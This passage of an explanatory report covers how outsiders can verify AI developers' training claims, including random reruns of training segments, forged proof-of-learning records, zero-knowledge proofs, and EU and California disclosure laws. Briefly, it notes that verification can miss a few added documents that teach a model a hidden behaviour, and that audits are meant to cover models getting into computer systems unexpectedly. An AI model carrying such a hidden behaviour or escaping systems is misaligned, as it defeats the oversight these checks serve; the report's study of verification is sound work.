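METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. By comparison, Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

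Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has some interest in those businesses trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

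### The auditors due by 31 December

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord they signed in September 2026. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post from 4 December, each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor, both "to monitor model safety". By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, which cover risks such as models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

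The announced commitments don't mention training data, training compute or the accuracy of training reports, so an auditor could do everything the companies have promised without checking any of these. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are still serious.

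The companies wouldn't have to write such rules from scratch. METR (2025) helped develop AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access, so it may consider METR or Accenture its auditor.

### Rerunning random parts of the training

Human inspectors depend on the company's records being genuine. A developer can make its records hard to alter later by running each file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. It gives the fingerprints to a verifier during training. Changing one word in a file would change its fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches the first. The verifier can then check the run in four steps:

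1. The developer commits to the code, settings, random seed and data order, and to the full training state at regular intervals.
2. After training, the verifier picks some of the segments between saved states at random.
3. The developer hands over the data and the starting state for those segments, and the verifier compares them with the fingerprints.
4. The verifier reruns each segment and compares the result with the next saved state.

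The public gets a pass or a fail, while the verifier sees the data and weights for the chosen segments only. If a fraction f of all segments are false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the reported training segments are false, a verifier who reruns 60 of them has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false segment. This assumes that the verifier picks segments at random after the developer has committed to them, and that rerunning a false segment always exposes it.

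| False segments | Chance that 60 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, so checking a very long run can be cheap. If DeepSeek had divided V3's 2.788 million GPU hours into 10,000 segments, sixty checks would take about 17,000 GPU hours, or roughly $33,000 at $2 an hour.

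Storage is a bigger problem. If each parameter needs 12 bytes, for the weight and two running averages, one training state of a model with 671 billion parameters takes about 8 terabytes. Saving 10,000 of them takes 80 petabytes. With only 1,000 segments, storage falls to 8 petabytes, but each segment is ten times as long, so the 60 checks repeat 6% of the run.

This method is good at exposing large lies, such as a false figure for total compute, but bad at catching contamination. A thousand test questions might come to 200,000 tokens, which would easily fit in one of DeepSeek's 10,000 segments of about 1.5 billion tokens each. A developer could hide all the questions in one segment, and 60 random checks would miss it more than 99% of the time.

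### Forged training records

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this kind of rerun in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly so that developers could prove they had trained a model and not stolen it. They tested it on small image classifiers. Rounding makes reruns drift, so their verifier accepts a result that is close enough to the saved state. To save effort, it checks the largest updates instead of random ones.

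The tolerance makes forgery possible, because someone with a stolen model can invent a series of earlier states, each differing from the next by less than the tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) described forgeries that took less computation than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that stricter settings would easily have stopped those forgeries. They then made forgeries that took even less computation and worked under many settings, and concluded that nobody could prove the method secure without a better understanding of how training works.

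Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) introduced "proof-of-training-data", which is meant to show what data produced a model. The developer has to commit to its random seed in advance, so it can't pick convenient initial weights or data order later. The verifier can also test the developer's claims about which documents it used in a segment of training. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so the next checkpoint should predict those documents unusually well.

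In experiments on small language models, these checks caught every known attack from the proof-of-learning literature. But they can miss small additions, such as a few documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour. The verifier also needs to see the training data.

If a verifier can rerun training exactly, it doesn't have to tolerate small differences that a dishonest developer could exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieved exact reruns across three types of Nvidia chip. The developer records how it rounded any number that fell close to the boundary between two values, and the verifier rounds it the same way. The largest model tested was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Gensyn's Open-1B, which can also be replayed exactly, is about 14 times larger, but its training was much slower than usual. DeepSeek-V3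 is about 400 times larger than Open-1B.

Even a perfect rerun shows only which text produced which weights. It can't show who wrote the text, so it wouldn't have settled whether DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The developer may also have done other runs that it never committed to. To catch those, Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors could then ask the developer to account for what each chip had been doing.

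### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need to see any of the data. The developer commits to the data and the final weights, then proves that the agreed training program produces those weights from that data. The verifier learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

Many of these systems turn every addition and multiplication in the program into an equation and combine the equations into polynomials. Two of the polynomials are identical if all the arithmetic is right and different if any of it is wrong. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if d is a trillion and the verifier tests one point chosen at random from 2¹²⁸, the chance of missing an error is less than one in 10²⁶. Adding random numbers to the calculation hides the data.

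Creating the proof takes far more work than the training itself. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), took about 15 minutes to prove one update, computed from 16 images, to an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof was 1.6 megabytes and took a fraction of a second to check, however many updates it covered. At that speed, proving about 656,000 updates to this small classifier, as many as the larger Olmo 3 model needed in pre-training, would take nearly 19 years.

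The time required depends heavily on the method. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for a simpler network of about the same size, which would reduce those 19 years to about a week. But Olmo 3 is 3,200 times larger than either network and processes far more data in each update.

It is easier to prove how a finished model produced an answer. *zkLLM* (2024) reports generating such a proof in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A company could use these proofs to show that the model behind its interface is the one whose scores it published, while keeping the weights private.

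Zero-knowledge proofs can also have security flaws. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that, with a standard way of building these proofs, someone could design a program so that a proof of a wrong result would pass. A verifier should therefore examine the program as well as the proof.

The proof also covers only the rule both sides agreed on. DeepSeek could in principle prove that its committed data passes its ten-word filter, but nobody could search the hidden text for reworded questions that the filter misses.

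### Claims that need no training details

An outsider can check some claims without knowing how the developer trained the model. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language with a checking program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Anyone with the proof can run the checker, and Google doesn't have to reveal the model's weights, data or compute. A memorised proof would be just as valid as a new one.

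People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the checker will accept a proof of the easy version. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 gives 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0.

A valid proof is also weak evidence about the model's general ability. Suppose a company announces that its model solved 60 of 100 open problems without human help. Anyone can check the 60 proofs. But an outsider would need the company's records to find out whether it tried only 100 problems, or whether a mathematician suggested the key ideas.

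## What disclosure laws require and what companies have filed

Nearly all of the inspections described so far were voluntary, but disclosure laws leave companies less choice. The European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Neither rule requires developers to publish enough for anyone else to repeat the training. EU law also requires developers to document much more than the public summary contains, but only regulators and business customers can see that documentation.

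### Who sees what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 53*, providers of these models have four duties:

| What the provider must produce | Who can see it | Does the open-source exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
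| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | No duty to publish it | No |
| A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content | Everyone | No |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The EU amended the Act in 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Article 53.

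The duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so DeepSeek doesn't yet have to publish a summary for R1, which it released in January 2025.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a free licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. It doesn't have to release any data or training code, so a model as hard to reproduce as R1 can qualify. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of that, by the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute.

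The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what a model provider's technical documentation must contain. The provider must give the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons for them. It must also state the type and origin of the data and the number of data points, and explain how it obtained, selected and filtered the data. It must report training compute, training time and energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report their evaluation methods and results, and describe any adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

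The AI Office could use this file to check a closed model's compute figures the way outsiders can check DeepSeek-V3's, but the check would still depend on the provider's own numbers.

The file still wouldn't contain enough information to repeat the training run. Annex XI doesn't require the data itself, the order of the data, the training code, the random seeds or a log of changes. It may cover some settings, such as the learning rate, because it requires "design specifications" of the training process. But providers have to include details only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so they could dispute whether a particular setting is required.

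Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets out a shorter list of information for companies that build on the model. It includes the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the data, but not the training compute.

The Act protects trade secrets differently depending on who receives the information. To protect their trade secrets, providers can withhold some details from the documents they give business customers. The AI Office can demand information that includes trade secrets, but its officials must keep them confidential. Nothing in the public summary can be kept confidential once it is published, so the Act requires less detail there.

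The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show compliance, includes a Model Documentation Form that gives providers a format for the technical documentation. For each item, the form indicates whether the AI Office, national authorities or business customers may receive it. Signatories agree to keep old versions for ten years after a model's release, which would help an investigator see what a company had written before a dispute began. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

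### What the public summary contains

The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) starts with the provider, the model and the overall size of the training data. It then covers public datasets, licensed and other private data, scraped web pages, users' data and synthetic data. Providers must also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

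For text, the template offers three size ranges: under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The middle range would include both Wren's two billion tokens of children's stories and Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens, so it is too wide to use for checking a claim about training compute.

The template is most specific about scraped pages. Providers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. A newspaper could find its site on the list, but the list doesn't show which articles the provider used or how many times it trained on them.

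In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a policy group that had proposed its own template, welcomed parts of the Commission's version, which covers every stage from pre-training to post-training and sorts the sources much as the group had suggested. But Open Future had wanted exact figures and more on licensed data, and complained that the Commission had "watered down" the detail. The Commission calls its template a "common minimal baseline" in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), so it presumably wasn't trying to set a high standard.

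OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little a provider can write. It lists Common Crawl as its only public dataset. Other companies' statements about their data are similar. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Mistral's documentation for Mistral 3 Large, which lists public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data and conversations with Mistral's products. Google's list is nearly the same.

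Filing can also be inconsistent. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that large developers are avoiding their duty to disclose information about training data. Kieran Maynard, who has been collecting the published summaries into one dataset, reaches a milder conclusion in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Maynard calls the template "deliberately modest" and finds that the collection reveals more about the state of the regulation than about the models.

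### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had duties that the Commission had no power to enforce, according to the Commission's page on its enforcement powers. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to correct problems, and impose fines.

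Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for failing to supply documents it requested.

The Commission seems most likely to fine a provider that files no summary or a false one. If a provider ticks the right boxes and writes one uninformative sentence under each, the Commission would have to argue that an answer to its own template was not "sufficiently detailed".

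False summaries are hard for outsiders to detect because they can't see a dataset that the provider left out. An engineer who had worked on that dataset would know the summary was wrong. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission announced a secure AI Office tool that may help, which lets people who work with AI providers report possible violations. The public and companies that build on the models each have a separate tool for complaints. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, giving it some of the technical skill it needs to question a provider's answers.

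### California's twelve topics

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to generative AI systems available to the public, whether free or paid. Developers must post the required information on their own websites before they release a system or substantially update it. They must also cover systems released since the start of 2022. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, this includes systems no longer in regular use.

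*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's twelve topics. The table shows answers that Wren's makers might give.

| Topic | Possible answer for Wren |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | One publisher of children's books |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It teaches simple English |
| Number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary | One to three million stories |
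| Types of data | Fiction for children |
| Whether intellectual property rights protect any of it | Yes, copyright |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed it | Licensed |
| Whether it includes personal information | No |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | No |
| Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it | Duplicates removed, to avoid repetition |
| When the developer collected it, and whether collection continues | 2024, finished |
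| When the developer first used it | March 2025 |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | No |

These answers might well satisfy the law, but they wouldn't help anyone test Wren's main claims. They don't include the stories or their order in training. They also don't reveal the contamination, because none of the twelve topics covers overlap between training data and tests.

The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft in US airspace, and national security systems available only to a federal body. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* notes that the law also has no explicit exemption for trade secrets.

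AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. According to Popular AI, a state legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. That statute allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Unless a court finds a very large number of violations, this is a small risk for a large AI company compared with an EU fine.

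### What companies filed in California

OpenAI's filing describes the data for its various systems together. It lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's filing also names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, reports that Anthropic is working to comply.

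Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the law's author, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, wanted people to be able to "compare competing systems and services". OpenAI's filing makes it difficult to compare even two of the company's own models. OpenAI disclosed more under EU law, in a summary that covers a single model and names three earlier models as sources of synthetic data. The difference suggests that companies give better answers on a fixed form than in response to a list of topics, even when the form is mostly boxes.

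People can learn little from either filing about whether their own work was used. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, trained on a particular drawing. A good summary might name a dataset and its collection dates, which the illustrator could then investigate, but AB 2013 doesn't require a searchable list of works.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, describes training datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

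xAI relies on three parts of the US Constitution, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. It argues that the law forces it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and takes its property without compensation, contrary to the Fifth. Under the Fourteenth, it argues that the law is too vague for a company to know what to publish.

In January, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, meaning speech connected with selling a product, which US courts let governments regulate more freely. He therefore applied a test called intermediate scrutiny and found that, on the evidence so far, xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

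xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California's reply, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), was that facts that help consumers choose between models are "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University backed the state in an outside brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that people need such information to make decisions as citizens as well as consumers.

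California argues that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible for a source that nobody else has thought of, but much less so for "public internet data", which every competitor already uses.

CAIDP makes a different objection, that xAI took other people's personal data and copyrighted work and is now claiming them as its own secret. This objection is legally weaker than it looks, because a company's selection of material can be a trade secret even if each item in it is public, just as a restaurant's choice of suppliers can be.

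How much detail the law requires is a difficult question for both xAI and California. If summaries as vague as the existing ones are enough, xAI loses very little by publishing one, but consumers also learn very little, which weakens the state's reason for the law. If California can insist on more detail, the summaries become more useful, but xAI has more reason to fear exposing its secrets. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

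The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, and the district court has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends. A ruling either way would therefore not settle whether the law is constitutional, though it would probably affect other laws. In Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, supporters of AB 2013 who filed a brief in the case warn that a federal disclosure law would probably face the same challenge.

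### State laws on frontier models

A second Californian law, SB 53, is about catastrophic risk, though it also has "transparency" in its title. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 100 times the pre-training compute of the larger Olmo 3. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing severe risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

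SB 53 doesn't require a summary of the training data and lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, so a company can comply fully without revealing anything about its data mixture. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea behind the law. Companies know most about the risks, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies powers to verify that evidence. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

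According to the report, New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. These laws could produce useful evidence about how a finished model behaves and how its developer responds to problems, but they aren't designed to make training reproducible.

### The laws in force compared with a rerun

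The EU and California ask for only a few of the things an outsider needs to repeat a training run:

| Needed for a rerun | EU public summary | EU file for regulators | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Large public datasets and main web domains by name, others by type | Type and origin | Sources or owners, in summary | No |
| The data itself | No | No | No | No |
| Filters | Copyright opt-outs and illegal content only | Methods | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | No |
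| Exact mixture and order | No | No | No | No |
| Architecture | No | Yes | No | No |
| Learning rate and other settings | No | Perhaps in part | No | No |
| Code, seeds and starting weights | No | No | No | No |
| Log of changes during the run | No | No | No | No |

None of these laws requires companies to publish enough detail to retrain a model or even build a similar one. The required public disclosures also don't include enough to estimate the cost of training, although DeepSeek had published enough to estimate V3's cost before any of the laws applied to it.

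Legislators wrote the EU's summary requirement mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights over the data, and California's for consumers. Copyright holders don't need technical details such as the learning rate, but both laws fall short of their own purposes if a photographer can't find out whether a company used her pictures.

### Contents without reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a much longer list of a dataset's contents wouldn't explain why the developer included them, and that people need the reasons in order to challenge the choice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, for example, but nobody outside knows how these find new pages or decide which to collect first. A summary that says "data obtained by crawlers" leaves out these decisions, which can favour older, well-linked English-language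 sites run by institutions, according to research Orr cites.

Orr also argues that developers assemble datasets by trial and error but then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers can't tell that there were choices to make. Meta's OPT logbook is a rare exception, though it covers the training run and not the choice of data.

The criticism is right about the current filings. As Orr points out, copyright holders can't learn from OpenAI's California summary whether the training data includes their work, let alone why. But explaining why data was chosen doesn't replace disclosing what it contains. The laboratory's reasons for choosing Wren's stories, for example, would not have exposed the contamination, since the laboratory didn't know the test questions were there. An author who suspects a company of using pirated books also needs a list of titles more than an explanation.

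European law already requires some of what Orr wants. Under Annex XI, providers must document why they made their main design choices and how they selected their data. They give this documentation to the AI Office, and only on request. Publishing these explanations would answer much of Orr's complaint without releasing any data, although a company could still leave out the messy parts of the process.

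### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Members of Congress have proposed several, and the most detailed on training data is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced in March. The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a year to write disclosure rules.

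The bill would cover companies whose models have more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or perform well at tasks that could pose serious risks. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. Covered companies would have to disclose where their training data came from, how they collected it, its broad size and composition, the computing power used and the model's test results. Some of this would go only to the FTC. Companies could include the public part in an ordinary system card instead of a separate document.

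The bill's important addition is training compute, which neither the EU's public summary nor AB 2013 includes. It would still not require companies to disclose the data, code or settings. It lets companies redact information for security or to comply with other federal laws, but it doesn't list trade secrets as a reason, so a company in xAI's position would probably object. It also exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. Under a loose definition, a developer could avoid the rules by releasing only a model's weights.

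Several other proposals would require some kind of disclosure:

| Proposal | Main disclosure | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Product information before a system's release | The Department of Energy |
| CLEAR Act, February 2026 | Copyrighted works in the training data | The Register of Copyrights, with a public database |
| Trahan–Obernolte draft, June 2026 | Cybersecurity risks, safety incidents and AI's role in mass layoffs | Not specified in early reports |
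| Coons–Britt–Schatz–Lankford bill, September 2026 | Requirements for certain AI companies | Not specified in early reports, though the FTC would enforce them |

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, describes a bill that is mainly about testing for risks. *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026), from PYMNTS, describes the CLEAR Act, which would go furthest on the contents of datasets and would also apply to models already on the market. Copyright protects most web pages automatically, so if the law required an entry for each one, the disclosure notice for a model like Olmo 3 could have billions of entries.

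Two Democrats and two Republicans support the newest Senate disclosure bill, which Gold (2026) reported on 24 September in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Ten days earlier, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a separate draft from Senate negotiators. The draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, which could include AB 2013 depending on the final wording.

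AI companies have asked for a single federal rule so they don't have to follow different rules in each state. Semafor reported in *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* that the Trahan–Obernolte draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the proposal, and Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place.

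## Arguments for and against compulsory technical disclosure

No law yet requires developers to publish a full training recipe. The debate is mostly about whether to require more detail than the vague summaries companies file now, but less than a full recipe. Most arguments on both sides are strong for some kinds of information and weak for others. For example, the names of data sources matter a great deal to authors but very little to someone who wants to misuse a model. Rivals care about reinforcement learning settings, which hardly matter to authors at all.

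### Claims that buyers can't test

Lawmakers justified AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, largely as consumer protection. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill's history and reports that an Assembly committee thought Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data a product was trained on.

The argument for compulsory disclosure is most convincing for faults that a buyer can't discover by trying the product. A school can see whether Wren, the small model trained on children's stories, writes simple English. But if the school picked Wren over a rival because of its 62% reading score, it relied on a number that contamination had inflated, and only a search of the training stories would have revealed the contamination.

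The best reply to the case for compulsory disclosure is that buyers rarely read disclosures. Shen and colleagues give the example of American home loans, where 50 different forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. Buyers also need an alternative, and they may not have one if every good model has trained on most of the web. Shen and colleagues would therefore write disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can pass on what matters. That seems right, because one researcher who finds contamination can warn every buyer, even if most would never read the disclosure themselves.

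An objection that is harder to answer is that companies can meet a disclosure requirement without informing anybody. Advocates of AI transparency often hold up nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues point out that the United States has enforced them badly. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. When labels had to start declaring sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company runs less risk by reporting too much than too little.

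AI companies can protect themselves in the same way. In its AB 2013 filing, Google states that "Datasets may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". A sentence like this covers every possibility, so it can't be false and nobody can act on it. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's filing more detailed than Google's or OpenAI's, with some information on how the company acquires and processes data. But they judged none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal information. Orr would add that the filings give no reasons for any of the companies' choices.

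These failures are a strong argument against vague questions and a weaker one against compulsion. A developer told to "describe your data" can answer in generalities. If it is asked how many questions from a particular benchmark appear in its training data, the answer is a number that an inspector with access to the data can check. Shen and colleagues also recommend a standard format, a single agency with enough staff, and penalties in proportion to the offence, none of which California has for AB 2013.

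### What safety researchers need to know

A safety test can be contaminated just like a reading test. If a developer trains a model on a public set of dangerous questions and the model then refuses 99% of them, the result shows that it learned those refusals, but not how it will respond to new questions. Wan and colleagues argue that information about data is essential for reproducible research and for putting test results in context. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies lessons from computer security to AI, also argues that researchers who study bias or memorisation are studying the training data as much as the model.

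One argument against compulsory disclosure of training data is that outside testers have learned a lot about dangerous behaviour without seeing any, as the UK AI Security Institute did at OpenAI. Developers and outsiders also can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data. Shen and colleagues note that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since a developer can correct for a skewed dataset during training by giving some examples more weight.

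Training data can explain test results, although it can't replace the tests. Researchers spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing over why random rewards improved Alibaba's Qwen models, and a search of Alibaba's training data might have settled a large part of the argument in a week. That search would have required access for only a few research groups, which is a much smaller demand than publishing the data.

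### Copyright holders and the price of honesty

Authors and artists can't license, object to or sue over a use of their work that they don't know about. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the UK Parliament, Phelan asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on in enough detail for creators to find their own. The petition gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August 2026 that greater transparency can help rights holders, but promised only to look at best practice as part of a wider review.

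The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, opposes one such bill, California's AB 412. In a letter to the state senate, EFF (2026) pointed to more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the US, most of them over training data, and argued that uncertainty about the data had not stopped anyone from suing. Judges have sometimes assumed that the company used the disputed work. This is good evidence about those who sued, but uncertainty could still deter an illustrator who would have to pay a lawyer before finding out whether there was anything to sue over.

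EFF has a stronger argument when it says that developers can't meet the bill's central demand. AB 412 would make developers list the copyrighted works in their data, but nobody can search the US Copyright Office's records automatically on that scale. Some photographs on a sharing site may have registered copyrights while others don't. This objection applies to a list of works and owners, but not to a list of web domains, which the EU already requires, or to a tool that lets photographers search for their own work.

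Developers also worry that an honest report exposes them to lawsuits. Shen and colleagues think a company may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law, because the penalty is smaller than the damages it risks by complying. The gap is large in California, where the maximum penalty for a violation of AB 2013 is $2,500. Anthropic's settlement in the *Bartz* case came to about $3,000 for each book.

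Suppose a company has a similar collection of books, and its lawyers think that describing it honestly would raise the chance of a $1.5 billion settlement from 20% to 60%. (These percentages are invented.) Honesty then has an expected cost of

(0.6 − 0.2) × $1.5 billion = $600 million.

California would have to prove about 240,000 violations to match the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. But a company deciding whether to lie will multiply the fine by its chance of getting caught.

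A company that used pirated books may deserve to be sued, but that doesn't make its report honest. The fear of being sued also affects companies that may have done nothing wrong, since courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work is lawful, and even a company that wins has to pay for its defence.

### Who pays for research that everyone can read

xAI told a federal court that AB 2013 hands competitors "a roadmap", and lobbyists made much the same complaint while the bill was in the legislature. For the law's high-level summaries this is an exaggeration. For a real recipe it would be true. IBM's final pre-training run took only a fifth of what it spent on its small Granite model. A rival with the full recipe could pay for the final run and skip many of the other costs. If every company had to give its recipe away, each would have less reason to do the experiments and more reason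 to wait for somebody else's.

The same costs are also an argument for sharing, because companies that keep their experiments secret have to repeat one another's. The DAPO team had to work out five changes to match a result that DeepSeek presumably already knew how to reach. Smaller developers could also gain. One team, for example, used a corrected version of DeepSeek's formula to train a small mathematics model cheaply. The largest training recipes would mainly help other large companies, since nobody else has the chips to use them.

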